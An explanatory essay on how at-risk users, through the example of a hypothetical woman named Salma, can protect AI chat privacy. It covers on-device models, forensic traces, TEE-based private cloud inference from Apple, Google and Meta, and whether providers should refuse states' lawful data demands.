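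Choosing an American model reduces pro-Beijing slant but does not remove it. Ko (2026), in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, asked a model from the American company NVIDIA whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China. The probability of a yes was 0.91 when the question was in the simplified characters used in mainland China, and 0.06 when it was in the traditional characters used in Taiwan. Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament and has a stake in the issue, but anyone can rerun the test. He also found that "uncensored" versions, which hobbyists edit to stop a model from refusing requests, can keep the slant. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that two cloud models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, also gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English.

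All these tests concern Chinese politics, so they don't show how the models would answer Salma's question about her friend.

### What stays on the device

Running a model locally moves the conversation log from a company's server to the user's own storage, and some apps keep a very complete log. Murtuza (2026), in *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, installed three popular programs on clean Windows and Linux machines, typed the same ten prompts into each, and searched the disks as a police examiner would.

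Murtuza recovered all ten prompts and their answers from LM Studio, which has a graphical interface, along with the time of each chat. LM Studio can also keep copies of documents the user gave it, even after the user has deleted the chat. Ollama had saved every prompt typed into its command line but not the answers. In its interactive mode, llama.cpp left no prompts on the disk, although they were in the computer's memory while it ran. Programs that were easier to use tended to keep more. Murtuza didn't test phones, where what is kept depends on the app.

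A phone or computer can also record the conversation outside the AI app:

- **The download.** Salma's operator can see that she downloaded a large file from a site that hosts AI models, and the size may reveal which one. That shows an interest in AI and nothing about her question. She could avoid even this by copying the file from a friend's memory card.
- **The keyboard.** Many keyboards learn the words that their owner types and suggest them later, so "lesbian" could appear as a suggestion when her brother borrows the phone. Some keyboard apps also send typed text to their own servers.
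- **The screen.** Phones store a small picture of each open app for the screen that switches between them. Some Windows computers have a feature called Recall, which takes regular snapshots of the screen if the user turns it on.
- **Backups.** If the phone backs up the app's data to Google or Apple, a company holds a copy of her chats after all, and a government could demand it.
- **The model file.** The parameters don't change when someone uses the model, so an examiner can't recover her questions from them. But the file does record which model it is. A general-purpose model is fairly innocent, while one whose name advertises advice for gay users would be as dangerous as a dating app.

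A hybrid assistant handles simple requests with a small model on the phone and sends harder ones to a larger model on a server, as Apple's assistant features do. The user may not notice the difference. Salma's first question is short and might stay on her phone, but a small model would handle a long account of her friend, her job and her family badly. Her most revealing messages could be the most likely to leave the phone, and her safety would then depend on how the company protects the data on its servers. Here too, she can test which requests need the server by turning on airplane mode and checking which ones fail.

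### Encryption and forced unlocking

Full-disk encryption protects all these traces from someone who has the phone but can't unlock it. The phone scrambles everything in its storage with a key that it can recover only with the owner's passcode and a secret built into its chips. Most newer phones do this by default. A thief or police laboratory that removed the storage chip couldn't read anything on it.

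Encryption protects the data on a phone best when the phone is off, or when nobody has unlocked it since it last restarted. After the first unlock, the phone keeps some encryption keys in memory that forensic tools can sometimes use to read the data.

Encryption stops helping once the user unlocks the phone, as police in the Middle East and North Africa have forced detainees to do. Murtuza's experiments assume an unencrypted disk, and Salma is in much the same position once her phone is unlocked. A separate password on the AI app would keep her brother out, but an officer who saw the password prompt could demand that password too.

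The safer design is an app that holds the conversation only in memory and discards it on closing. The interactive mode of llama.cpp shows this is possible. An app for at-risk users could do this by default, with backups and keyboard learning turned off and a neutral name and icon. Salma could not reread an answer after closing the app, but nobody could force her to reveal a chat that no longer existed. An officer might refuse to believe the chat was gone and keep hurting her, and no software can prevent that.

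### Secrecy against help

The case for local inference is strongest for questions like Salma's first one. She wants to think through her feelings, and a fairly weak model could help her do that without knowing this year's law or the address of a clinic. Secrecy also matters most here, because the question by itself could incriminate her.

An on-device model is less suitable when the answer has to be correct and current. A woman working out how to claim asylum mainly needs accurate rules, and a small model's mistake could cause her claim to fail. A cloud service or a human adviser may be the smaller risk for her.

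A local model also lacks some of the safeguards of a cloud service. A provider that discovers its model gives bad advice can correct it for everyone within days, but a copy on a phone will repeat the advice until the owner replaces it. If a user becomes suicidal, a local model can suggest a helpline, though the number may be old or for the wrong country. Nobody will alert the contact she chose, which could help or harm her.

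No reviewer will notice someone using a local model to plan an attack. Attackers can already use these models because the developers have published the files and can't recall them, so discouraging at-risk users from running local models wouldn't take that ability away from attackers.

Organizations that support at-risk users could make up for part of the lost accuracy by writing and checking short, dated texts on HIV treatment, arrest and asylum in Hausa or Wolof. They could distribute these with an app whose model finds the right passage and explains it. The phone would still need about 6 GB of RAM to run the model. People with cheaper phones could read the texts without it, although police would find a folder of texts on the phone easier to understand than a model file.

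## Cloud processing that the provider cannot read

If Salma's phone can run only a small model, or none, she needs someone else's servers for harder questions. Apple, Google and Meta have each built a system meant to let users query a large model without the company being able to read their questions. The model runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area of a processor meant to keep data unreadable even to the machine's operator.

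Meta's version is probably the easiest for her to get, because it comes with WhatsApp, which has more than two billion users and runs on cheap phones. On May 13, 2026, Meta announced Incognito Chat, a temporary conversation with its Meta AI assistant. According to Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI*, nobody but the user can read these chats, not even Meta. Christakis calls this the first mass-market example of confidentiality that rests on design rather than on a promise. Apple introduced a similar system earlier, in 2024, but built it for the AI features of its own devices rather than as a private chatbot.

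### One question, step by step

Incognito Chat runs on a system called Private Processing. The steps below follow Meta's technical paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 20, 2026). They depend on remote attestation, in which the user's device checks a cryptographic proof of which software a remote machine is running. Suppose Salma asks whether her feelings for Nour mean she is a lesbian.

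1. **Connecting.** Her app contacts Meta with an anonymous token and through another company's relay, so Meta can pick a server without knowing who she is. She has to trust the two companies not to combine their records.
2. **Proof.** The app sends the server a fresh random number. The server's processor, made by AMD, has already computed a fingerprint of the software it started with, a short code that changes if anybody alters the software. It signs a report containing the fingerprint and tied to the random number, using a key unique to that chip. Salma has to trust AMD, and trust that nobody has extracted the key.
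3. **Checking.** The app checks the signature using an AMD key that WhatsApp has built into it. It also checks that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, has recorded the software in a log of releases, and that Meta hasn't since revoked it. If a check fails, the app doesn't send the question. Here she relies on Cloudflare to keep the log honestly and on WhatsApp to write an app that really makes these checks.
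4. **Encryption.** The app sets up an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE. The relay and Meta's other servers pass along data they can't read. She still has to trust her phone, because the question is readable there before the app encrypts it.
5. **Answering.** Software in the TEE decrypts the question and passes it to a language model, which runs on NVIDIA chips in a protected mode. This step is safe only if the hardware keeps other programs out and the software inside has no flaw that leaks data.
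6. **Returning the answer.** The reply travels back encrypted. The server then discards the session's keys and keeps no copy. Salma has to trust that the software has nowhere to save one.

When a user asks a follow-up question, her app sends the whole conversation again because the server keeps no copy. The provider would therefore have no stored chats to preserve under a court order like the one that stopped OpenAI from deleting chats in 2025.

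Attestation shows which software is running, but someone has to read the software to know whether it is safe. Meta releases its program files to "eligible researchers" and keeps the models and their standing instructions (system prompts) private. It can also hold back files that contain a confidential security fix, typically for up to 90 days. Cloudflare's log is a simple list rather than a Merkle tree, which links entries mathematically so that outsiders can detect a deleted or altered one. Outsiders therefore have to rely more on Cloudflare.

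### How the three systems differ

Apple's Private Cloud Compute originally ran only on Apple chips in Apple data centers. In June 2026 the company extended it to Google's data centers, using Intel and NVIDIA hardware. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes the safeguards. If tampering with a component could leak user data, proof of that component's integrity must rest on at least two independent manufacturers. Apple also keeps a permanent ledger of every Google machine in the system. Users' devices accept only software that Apple has approved, and Apple promises to publish all of it for inspection. The protections were incomplete at first because Apple planned to phase them in during a summer preview.

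Google's Private AI Compute began in November 2025 with a weaker form of proof. According to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), a phone checked only that the server controlled a certain secret key, which an internal Google service gave to servers whose software it had approved. The phone therefore relied on Google's own check of the software. Google published fingerprints of the software, but it was still only planning to allow outside inspection of the proofs.

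Ten consultants from the security firm NCC Group spent 100 working days reviewing the Google system. They concluded in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) that it protects users well against a rogue employee, but that user data could reach outsiders if Google "as a whole organization" decided to let it. Google could do this by having its central control system approve an altered server that copied the data. The consultants thought no provider could avoid having this power, because whoever designs the chips could always build in a way to leak data.

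In September 2026 Google published a tamper-proof public record of its server software and the results of a new audit. Help Net Security's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026) reports that phones will be able to check the software themselves before they send anything. This would bring Google closer to what Apple and Meta do.

| | Apple | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
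| What it covers | Apple Intelligence requests too demanding for the device | At launch, suggestions and recording summaries on Pixel phones | Incognito Chat, message summaries and writing help |
| Processors | Apple's own, or Intel and NVIDIA in Google's data centers | AMD and Google's own AI chips | AMD and NVIDIA |
| Who approves the software | Apple | Google | Meta |
| What outsiders can inspect | All program files | A public record of the software, extended in 2026 | Cloudflare's log, and program files for some researchers |

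All three systems originally kept nothing after a task ended. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced plans for an encrypted store that keeps a user's context across sessions and devices, with the keys held only on those devices. A government that seized only the store could not read the data. But if police also had the user's unlocked phone, they might be able to open months of the user's history, which the earlier design would not have kept. Google describes the store as a capability of the system and has not yet built it into a product.

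### What the auditors of Meta's system found

*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), an audit for Meta by the security firm Trail of Bits, lists 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. NCC Group found another 21, according to heise online's *Writing Help*. The most serious issues show how a valid proof can be misleading.

In one case, Meta's servers loaded some settings after the processor had taken the fingerprint. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that an insider could have used those settings to add code that recorded every message. The fingerprint would still have matched, so users' apps would not have detected the change.

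Another flaw was that the original design lacked the random number in step 2. Someone who broke into one TEE once could have saved its proof and keys, set up a fake server anywhere and shown users the old proof indefinitely. Meta added the random number so that each proof is valid for only one connection.

Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 issues before launch and partly fixed four. It chose to leave the other eight, all of which Trail of Bits had rated low-severity or informational. The result is encouraging because the auditors attributed the flaws to Meta's implementation rather than to the idea of a TEE. They also warned that other companies are likely to make the same mistakes.

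Both audits predate Incognito Chat by about nine months. NCC Group (2025) examined the service that summarizes messages, but a chatbot that holds long conversations and searches the web has more ways to leak data. At-risk users would benefit from a new public audit of the chatbot.

### Which chats it covers, and where

Incognito Chat protects only the conversations a user starts in that mode, not ordinary chats with Meta AI in the same app.

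Web searches leave the protected area even in Incognito Chat. When the model searches for current information, it writes a query and sends it unencrypted to Meta's ordinary servers, which pass it to a search engine. Meta doesn't attach the user's identity to the query. It limits queries to 100 characters each and five per question, and shows the user what the model searched for. Still, 500 characters is enough for "lesbian teacher girls' school" and the name of Salma's town. She can turn web search off, but the model will then be as out of date as one on her own phone.

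The feature's availability is harder to establish. In May 2026 Meta said that it would arrive "over the coming months", and Shrivastava, in *Meta brings incognito chat mode to WhatsApp, Meta AI app*, noted that the company gave no timetable for particular countries or devices. A user in Uganda therefore cannot assume that she has the incognito option for her chats with Meta AI and would need to check.

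The other two systems require expensive devices. Google's *Private AI Compute* lists the first uses as Magic Cue, a Pixel 10 feature that suggests useful information, and summaries in the Recorder app, but not the general Gemini chatbot. Apple's system needs a recent Apple device, and *Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors*, a question on Apple's developer forum, mentions gaps in availability in the EU and China. Apple has also let users pass requests to ChatGPT, and Private Cloud Compute doesn't protect those requests.

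OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear to offer consumers anything equivalent. Their temporary and incognito chats stay readable to the company until it deletes them. OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that its long-term plans include encrypting ChatGPT messages on the user's device so that even OpenAI can't read them. Anthropic has published research on running its models inside TEEs.

### Attacks on the hardware

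In 2025 several academic teams defeated the memory protection of widely used TEEs by attaching equipment to the servers. *Battering RAM*, by a team that included researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium, attacked Intel and AMD machines that had an older type of memory, with a device costing less than $50. *TEE.fail*, mostly by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, attacked machines that had the current type, with less than $1,000 of equipment. The *TEE.fail* team obtained keys from Intel machines that let them forge attestations, and could also undermine NVIDIA's protected mode, which depends on the processor next to the NVIDIA chip.

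These attacks require physical access to a server and control of its main software, so nobody could repeat them over the internet. The researchers tested their own machines and did not break into the services of Apple, Google or Meta. Intel and AMD replied that they don't design these products to withstand physical attacks, which leaves customers to keep intruders out of the building.

Providers can limit the damage by publishing the identities of the processors they use, as Meta began to do after the audit. Someone who extracts a key from an AMD server in their own lab shouldn't be able to pose as Meta, because the chip isn't on the list. Apple's hardware ledger should have a similar effect. Neither measure helps if the attacker can reach a listed machine.

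Meta also acknowledges that the NVIDIA chips it uses don't encrypt their own memory, or the data that passes between chips when several share one task. It relies partly on the high speed of these connections, and partly on nobody selling equipment to intercept them. That should stop a dishonest technician, but a state with its own engineers could try to build the equipment.

### When the state controls the data center

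A security service attacking from abroad needs to find a flaw in the software, and it loses access once the provider fixes it. If the server is on the state's own territory, the state can send people into the building. They can bring equipment, work on one machine for weeks and threaten staff who object. The vendors' advice to keep intruders out doesn't help, because a local court can order the provider to let them in.

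Local servers with TEEs would still be safer than those without them, because a TEE also protects text while the chips are processing it, which disk encryption can't do. But TEEs are weakest against an owner or government with unlimited physical access, so a provider shouldn't treat them as a reason to place at-risk users' chats in a hostile state.

Meta tries to make such attacks less useful by assigning requests to servers without knowing who sent them, so that a state can't direct Salma's question to a server it has broken into. Suppose the state has compromised 1 server in 1,000 and she starts four conversations a day, each on a randomly chosen server. Over a year, or 1,460 conversations, the chance that at least one lands on a compromised server is about 77 percent. The state would then have the conversation up to that point, since her app resends it with every question, but not her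 name unless the text or her IP address revealed it.

Random assignment also protects her less if the system sends everyone in her country to the same local servers. Meta considers region when it chooses a server, and Trail of Bits noted that an attacker could target users by region, although the firm rated this as informational. Oppressive governments are often interested in a whole population, so they may not need to pick out one user.

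### Computing without decrypting

With homomorphic encryption, a server can work on Salma's question without decrypting it. Her phone turns the question into numbers and encrypts them. The server can add and multiply the encrypted numbers, which is most of what a language model does, and her phone decrypts the result. She wouldn't have to trust a chip maker or a data center to keep her question secret. However, each operation takes far longer on encrypted numbers than on ordinary ones. In *THOR* (2025), Moon, Yoo and colleagues needed about 10 minutes on one graphics chip to run BERT-base on a text of 128 tokens. BERT-base is a 2018 model that analyzes text but can't hold a conversation. A small chatbot model with 8 billion parameters is about 70 times as large and has to run again for every token it writes.

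Secure multiparty computation divides the work among several organizations so that none of them sees the question. Suppose Salma wants two servers to triple the number 17 without learning it. Her phone splits it into 5 and 12 and sends one part to each. The servers return 15 and 36, and her phone adds them to get 51. Real systems choose the parts at random from a huge range, so one part alone reveals nothing. Multiplying two secret numbers is harder because the servers must exchange messages each time, and a language model requires billions of multiplications. In *PUMA* (2023), Dong, Lu and colleagues ran a model with 7 billion parameters across three servers in about five minutes per token. At that speed, a 300-token answer would take about 25 hours. The question also stays secret only if the organizations refuse to pool their parts, even when a government orders them to.

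Researchers have since made both methods faster, but both are still far slower than an ordinary chatbot. Anderson and colleagues judged that, for the foreseeable future, any practical AI system will have to process readable data on hardware whose maker the user trusts.

### What Incognito Chat leaves exposed

A TEE hides what Salma writes but not the fact that she has an account. WhatsApp requires a phone number, which in many countries can be traced to an identity document. According to TheRouter's *WhatsApp Incognito Chat Launches with Meta AI Private Processing*, a weak source but a plausible claim, Meta can still detect that an account has used Incognito Chat. Meta also acknowledges in its technical paper that after a server is selected anonymously, some requests go directly to it, which may reveal the user's IP address to Meta. These records reveal much less than a chat. Millions of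 people use WhatsApp for other purposes, so having the app on her phone is unlikely to make anyone suspicious.

The system also doesn't protect an unlocked phone. Incognito messages disappear by default, according to Help Net Security's *WhatsApp adds Incognito Chat for private Meta AI conversations*, so Salma's brother shouldn't find them the next day, but an officer who takes the phone while the chat is open can read all of it. WhatsApp also offers a report that lets users check what they have sent to Private Processing and which software handled it. The report is useful to researchers, but it can contain the messages themselves, so a saved copy is a record the police could find. It is off by default, and Salma would be safer leaving it that way.

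A government could try to force the provider to change the software. In the best-known attempt, in 2016, the FBI obtained an order for Apple to write software that would help it get into a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple fought the order, and the FBI withdrew its demand after getting into the phone another way. An order against a system like Meta's could target the software on the user's device or on the provider's servers.

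Public logging makes it difficult to alter the server software secretly, because Meta would have to record the altered version in Cloudflare's log before users' apps would accept it. But the log shows only that something has changed, and researchers might wait up to 90 days for the files if Meta claimed that they contained a confidential security fix. The system prompts are a subtler weakness because outsiders never get to read them. In principle, a state could order Meta to add an instruction that made the model put personal details into its web searches, which leave the TEE unencrypted. Salma could notice this by looking at the searches and prevent it by turning web search off.

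The app is an easier target. An altered version of WhatsApp could copy her question before encrypting it, and no check on the server would detect that. Sending this version to only one user would probably also require help from Apple's or Google's app store, and researchers might find it if it were sent to everyone.

There is no public evidence that a government has forced such a change on any of the three systems. A hostile state without a foothold in Meta would struggle to do so. Meta treats its own insiders and its hardware suppliers as separate threats, and its design does not address collusion between them. But Meta, AMD, NVIDIA and Cloudflare are all American companies, so the United States government might be able to arrange such collusion. This risk is more relevant to a woman in Texas asking about an abortion than to Salma.

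A state that can't read the chats can ban the service. China has blocked WhatsApp for years. Blocking it elsewhere would cut off families and businesses, so a government might prefer to demand that Meta remove only Incognito Chat. Apple stopped offering its strongest cloud encryption to new British users in February 2025, after the United Kingdom demanded access to encrypted data. If Meta removed Incognito Chat, Salma might go back to an ordinary chatbot that keeps her conversations.

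### Preventing harm in chats that nobody can read

A provider that can't read a chat also can't warn anyone about it. If the Tumbler Ridge shooter had used Incognito Chat, no reviewer would have seen the conversations, so nobody could have considered calling the police. The provider also couldn't report child abuse material to the authorities. Christakis points out that this reopens the debate about encryption in a new setting, because the provider is one of the parties to the conversation.

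That difference gives the provider a safety option it doesn't have with messages between two people. Its model processes every word, so it can refuse to help plan an attack, and it can urge a suicidal user to call a helpline. Safety software can also run inside the TEE. Google has programs there that check each answer before it reaches the user. Meta's system can classify what users write, and Meta designed it so that the company can't learn the result, even from the amount of data passing between the system's programs.

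Refusing to help may not stop a determined attacker, who can ask another chatbot or run a model on his own computer. Police could still examine his phone and purchases and question the people who know him, as they do when suspects use encrypted messages. But they would lose some early warnings. A provider can reduce that harm by leaving its most dangerous capabilities out of the private mode.

A provider could also program the TEE to send an alert when it detects a serious threat, and list that function in the public log so that users know about it. Such an alert might have caught the Tumbler Ridge shooter. But once a system can report a planned shooting, any government can order the provider to make it report blasphemy or homosexuality too. Apple faced this objection in 2021, when it proposed scanning users' photos for child abuse before they reached its cloud, and it abandoned the plan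 the following year.

The absence of an alert helps protect somebody like Salma. If she writes about her brother's threats and the knife under her pillow, nobody can misread her and send the local police, but nobody can send help either, so the model's answer has to be good enough to help her get through the night.

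## When a provider should refuse a state's lawful demand

Most AI providers can still read the conversations they store, so they are able to comply when a government orders them to hand those conversations over. Suppose a court in Salma's country orders a provider to disclose her chats. The order is genuine and valid under local law, and the offense is being gay. The offense could also be leaving a religion or, for a Uyghur user, teaching his children to pray. The state's ability to force the provider to comply depends on the provider's presence in the country, but whether the provider should comply is a separate question, which Yahoo faced in China in 2004.

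### Yahoo and Shi Tao

In April 2004 Shi Tao, a journalist in Changsha, attended a meeting about a classified document with instructions for the media on how to help prevent unrest before the anniversary of the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. That night he emailed his notes from a Yahoo China account to the editor of a pro-democracy website in New York.

Woo (2007), in *The Disclosure of Email Subscriber's Personal Data by Email Service Provider*, reconstructs what Yahoo did next. Woo, then Hong Kong's privacy commissioner, investigated because a Hong Kong company owned Yahoo China. The Chinese security service first asked for the user's data by email, and Yahoo China insisted on a formal order. An officer delivered one by hand on April 22. Yahoo China's lawyers checked that it was valid, staff retrieved the records from servers in China, and the lawyers confirmed that the records matched the order.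 Yahoo China then disclosed the registration details, login records and some of the emails.

Shi had registered under another name, and Yahoo said it didn't know who he was. The verdict cites account information from Yahoo that linked an IP address to a telephone line at his newspaper at 11:32:17 p.m. on the night of the email. After a two-hour trial, the court sentenced him to ten years for illegally providing state secrets to foreign entities. He left prison in August 2013, according to *Chinese Authorities Release Journalist and Democracy Advocate Shi Tao Early* (2013), a notice from the CECC, a US government commission on China. MacKinnon's *Shi Tao, Yahoo!, and the lessons for corporate social responsibility* (2007) recounts that Yahoo had also given the Chinese authorities information about three other dissidents, who received sentences of four, eight and ten years.

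Yahoo's records may not have decided the case, because the court also had Shi's confession and his notebook from the meeting. Nobody outside the investigation knows whether the police could have found him without the company's help.

Yahoo argued that it had to obey the law wherever it operated, and that refusing could have sent its Chinese employees to prison. Two experts on Chinese law disagreed about whether withholding the data would have been criminal obstruction, which carried up to three years in prison. Woo, Hong Kong's Privacy Commissioner, accepted that the company's fear of punishment was genuine. His investigation found no breach of Hong Kong's privacy law, according to the Commissioner's *Privacy Commissioner released investigation report against email service provider* (2007).

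Yahoo's general counsel, Michael Callahan, also defended the company by telling the US Congress in 2006 that it "had no information about the nature of the investigation", but the order named the suspected crime. Callahan later explained that a lawyer working for Yahoo in Hong Kong had not thought this important enough to send headquarters a full translation. He argued that knowing the suspected crime would have made no difference, because the order would have been just as binding.

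At a hearing in November 2007, Congressman Tom Lantos told Yahoo's leaders that "morally you are pygmies", according to InternetNews' *Yahoo Settles Chinese Dissident Lawsuit*. A week later, Yahoo settled a lawsuit brought by Shi, another prisoner named Wang Xiaoning, and Wang's wife. According to the appeals court opinion in *He Depu v. Yahoo! Inc* (Garland, 2020), Yahoo paid $3.2 million to each man's family and $17.3 million into a fund, mainly to help people from China imprisoned there for expressing their views.

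Other dissidents later sued over the fund, alleging that only 4 percent of it, or about $690,000, had reached dissidents, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Depu et al v. Oath Holdings, Inc. et al* (2021). The case ended in 2025 with a $5.425 million settlement, including at least $3 million for a new fund, according to Slashdot's *Yahoo Will Give Millions To a Settlement Fund For Chinese Dissidents*.

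In 2004, Yahoo China followed a procedure close to the one AI providers promise today. The company demanded a formal order, had lawyers check it and handed over the data the order specified. The main thing missing was a human rights condition like OpenAI's.

### The case for obeying local law

A company that refuses a valid order puts its judgment above a country's criminal law. Nobody in that country chose the company's managers, and most people there may support the law. Americans would object if a Chinese provider ignored a valid US warrant because its managers thought American drug laws were unjust. If every company obeyed only the laws it approved of, police would have no reliable way to investigate crimes that leave evidence on foreign servers.

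Outsiders have also misjudged other cultures. From 1885 to 1951 Canada banned the potlatch, a gift-giving ceremony of Indigenous peoples on the Pacific coast, because officials and missionaries considered it wasteful and uncivilized. Britain wrote many of today's laws against same-sex acts into its colonies' penal codes, also believing that it was improving the colonies. Those officials were sure of their judgment, so an American lawyer who feels sure that a foreign law is barbaric could also be wrong.

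The people who suffer for a refusal are often local employees who didn't make the decision. A manager in California can refuse more easily when someone else would go to jail. In March 2016, Brazilian police arrested a Facebook executive because WhatsApp, which Facebook owns, had not produced messages in a drug-trafficking case. States may increasingly target local staff in this way, according to a statement in *Jurisdictional Assertions & Limits*, a page by the Global Network Initiative, a human rights group whose members include companies such as Google.

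The best argument for deference is that refusal could harm the at-risk users themselves. If a government blocks a provider for refusing an order, these users may switch to a domestic chatbot, which hands over everything. Suppose 10,000 at-risk people use a foreign service that discloses the chats of five of them a year. After the government blocks it, half give up chatbots and half switch to a domestic provider that discloses the chats of 1 user in 200. The police would then get the chats of 25 people a year. On these invented numbers, the refusal would reduce disclosures only if fewer than 1,000 people switched. Some companies believe that they can respect human rights better by staying in a difficult country than by leaving, according to Global Network Initiative's *The Operation of the GNI Principles when Local Law Conflicts*.

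### The case for refusing

The argument from sovereignty holds only if a law represents the people who live under it. Salma never agreed to a law against her, and as part of a small minority she probably couldn't get it repealed even in a fair election. Murderers and thieves don't consent to the criminal law either, but a law against theft also protects the thief's belongings, so he has a reason to accept it even when it is used against him. Salma has no such reason to accept a law against loving another woman, because she gets no benefit from it.

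Wrongly disclosing a user's chats is also harder to undo than wrongly refusing an order. After a refusal, the police can look for other evidence or persuade a court in the provider's own country to issue a new order. Once the provider hands over Salma's chats, nobody can take back what her father or the police now know. This argument is weaker in an emergency, when someone could die because of a delay.

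Disclosure also makes the provider a participant in the harm that follows. In an example by the philosopher Bernard Williams, someone offers George, an unemployed chemist, a job developing chemical and biological weapons. George hates the work but knows that a more zealous chemist will take the job if he refuses. Williams argued that people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves, and that comparing outcomes ignores it. A provider that hands over five people's chats has helped to imprison them, even if a domestic company would have exposed 25. A strict utilitarian would disagree and compare only the number of people imprisoned in each case.

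However, even the utilitarian argument mostly supports staying in the country, and a provider can stay without obeying every order. The government may not want to anger millions of users and local businesses by blocking the service over one man's chats. If the provider obeys before finding out whether the government would block the service, it gives up its only leverage.

Outsiders' past mistakes aren't a clear reason to obey either. In the Canadian and British examples, a powerful government used criminal law against practices it thought immoral. If an AI provider had existed in 1920 and obeyed Canadian law, it would have helped the police find people who held potlatches. Respect for other cultures can therefore be a reason to refuse a state's demand.

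People in China also objected to Yahoo's conduct. Liu Xiaobo, still living in Beijing, wrote to Yahoo's co-founder Jerry Yang that "Profit makes you dull in morality." Zhao Jing, a Chinese blogger, wrote that Chinese internet users would benefit if such a company shut down or left for good.

### Whose culture the law protects

In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), the political philosopher Will Kymlicka sorts claims made in the name of culture into external protections and internal restrictions. External protections limit the larger society's power over a group, for example by letting the group keep its land or run schools in its own language. Internal restrictions limit the freedom of the group's own members, for example by punishing those who leave its religion. He argues that liberals can support external protections that make groups more equal, but should reject internal restrictions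 on members' basic liberties.

A government that prosecutes apostates wants the data to enforce an internal restriction, though it may make its demand sound like a request for external protection by telling a foreign provider to respect its culture. A Uyghur user, by contrast, belongs to the group that needs protecting, and the Chinese state is the larger society, so deferring to Chinese law would do nothing for his culture.

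Kymlicka was writing mainly about minorities inside liberal states, and he was wary of outsiders who impose liberal values by force, especially on other countries. That caution would be a reason to oppose economic sanctions or an invasion. It is a much weaker reason to oppose a provider's refusal to hand over Salma's chats, because the refusal doesn't stop her government from enforcing its law with evidence it collects itself.

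In *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1999), Susan Moller Okin argued that a cultural group's more powerful members, usually older men, tend to speak for it, and that special rights for the group can strengthen their control over women and girls. In *Multicultural Jurisdictions* (2001), Ayelet Shachar used the term "paradox of multicultural vulnerability" to describe how a policy meant to protect a minority can leave some of its members worse off. She proposed that the state and the religious community divide authority over matters such as marriage, so that members could turn to one when the other failed them.

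Salma has nowhere to turn in her own country, because her family, her religious leaders and the courts all agree. But she and Nour grew up in its culture and are authorities on it too. A provider that treats the prosecutor's view as the country's view is siding with the prosecutor.

### What human rights standards ask of a company

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty, binds states and not companies, but it sets out which rights are at stake:

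- Article 17 forbids "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with privacy. In *Toonen*, the UN Human Rights Committee held that interference can be arbitrary even when a statute allows it. The fact that an order is valid under local law therefore doesn't settle the question.
- Article 18 protects the freedom to have or adopt a religion or belief. A state may limit how people practice their religion, for example to protect public safety, but it may not limit what they believe. There is no exception that would allow it to punish someone for leaving a religion.
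- Article 19 protects opinions absolutely and expression with limits. States can restrict expression when this is necessary for reasons such as public order or morals, and a blasphemy prosecutor would cite both. In 2011 the Committee concluded that bans on blasphemy breach the Covenant unless they target incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence.
- Article 26 guarantees everyone the equal protection of the law without discrimination. Article 27 adds that members of ethnic, religious and linguistic minorities may enjoy their own culture.

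The Covenant requires states to change laws that conflict with these articles, but this is of limited use to a provider that has received an order under a law the state hasn't changed. Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Malaysia have never joined the Covenant, and China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it.

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, apply to companies but are not law. Under Principle 23, companies should obey the law and respect human rights wherever they operate. If they can't do both, they should "seek ways to honour" human rights principles. They should also treat the risk of contributing to gross abuses as a matter of legal compliance, as they would a risk of bribery. This last part is the firmest, but the principle doesn't define "gross". Helping a court impose a death sentence for apostasy surely qualifies,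 but helping it impose a fine for blasphemy might not.

The third standard grew partly out of the Yahoo affair. Yahoo, Google and Microsoft were already developing voluntary rules when Yahoo settled the lawsuit, and the Global Network Initiative (GNI) began in 2008. *The GNI Principles* repeats the duty to both obey the law and respect human rights. Where the two conflict, companies should "avoid, minimize, or otherwise address the adverse impact" of a government's demand, and be able to show their efforts. They must always try to protect the safety and liberty of their staff. They have also agreed to consider challenging unwarranted demands in court, according to FindLaw, a legal information site.

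None of this requires a provider to refuse. GNI also doesn't tell members whether to enter or leave a country, though it expects them to assess the human rights impact first. It accepts that a government may block a company for following the principles, which cover only privacy and freedom of expression. They would apply to a demand about an apostate's chats because the chats are private, but they don't cover his right to leave his religion.

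A company may also struggle to prove its efforts. When Woo asked to see the order in Shi's case, Yahoo's Hong Kong company replied that documents about a criminal investigation might be Chinese state secrets. GNI partly overcomes this secrecy by having independent assessors examine companies' policies and individual cases in confidence, but users never see the results for a particular case.

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) says Facebook, Google and Microsoft were members by 2017, so the companies behind Meta AI, Gemini and Copilot have made these commitments. OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced that it has joined. The human rights condition in OpenAI's policy doesn't name the Covenant, the Guiding Principles or GNI. A named standard would give Salma's lawyer something specific to hold the company to.

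### Four responses to three orders

Suppose a state sends a provider three orders, each for a user's chats. The first user is a man charged with sodomy over a relationship with another adult. The second is a student charged with blasphemy, who asked the chatbot to help him write down his doubts about scripture. The third is a man police suspect of murdering his wife. The provider could comply narrowly, refuse, or withdraw from the country. It could also have arranged beforehand to hold no data.

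| Response | Sodomy charge | Blasphemy charge | Murder inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply narrowly | A few messages can convict him | The disclosed message may be the offense itself | Police get the relevant evidence |
| Refuse | Police need another source, such as his phone | The same | Police may lose evidence of a killing |
| Withdraw | The state loses leverage, but old chats remain until someone deletes them | The same | Police must ask the provider's home government |
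| Hold nothing | The provider has no chats to disclose | The same | The provider can't help, even if it wants to |

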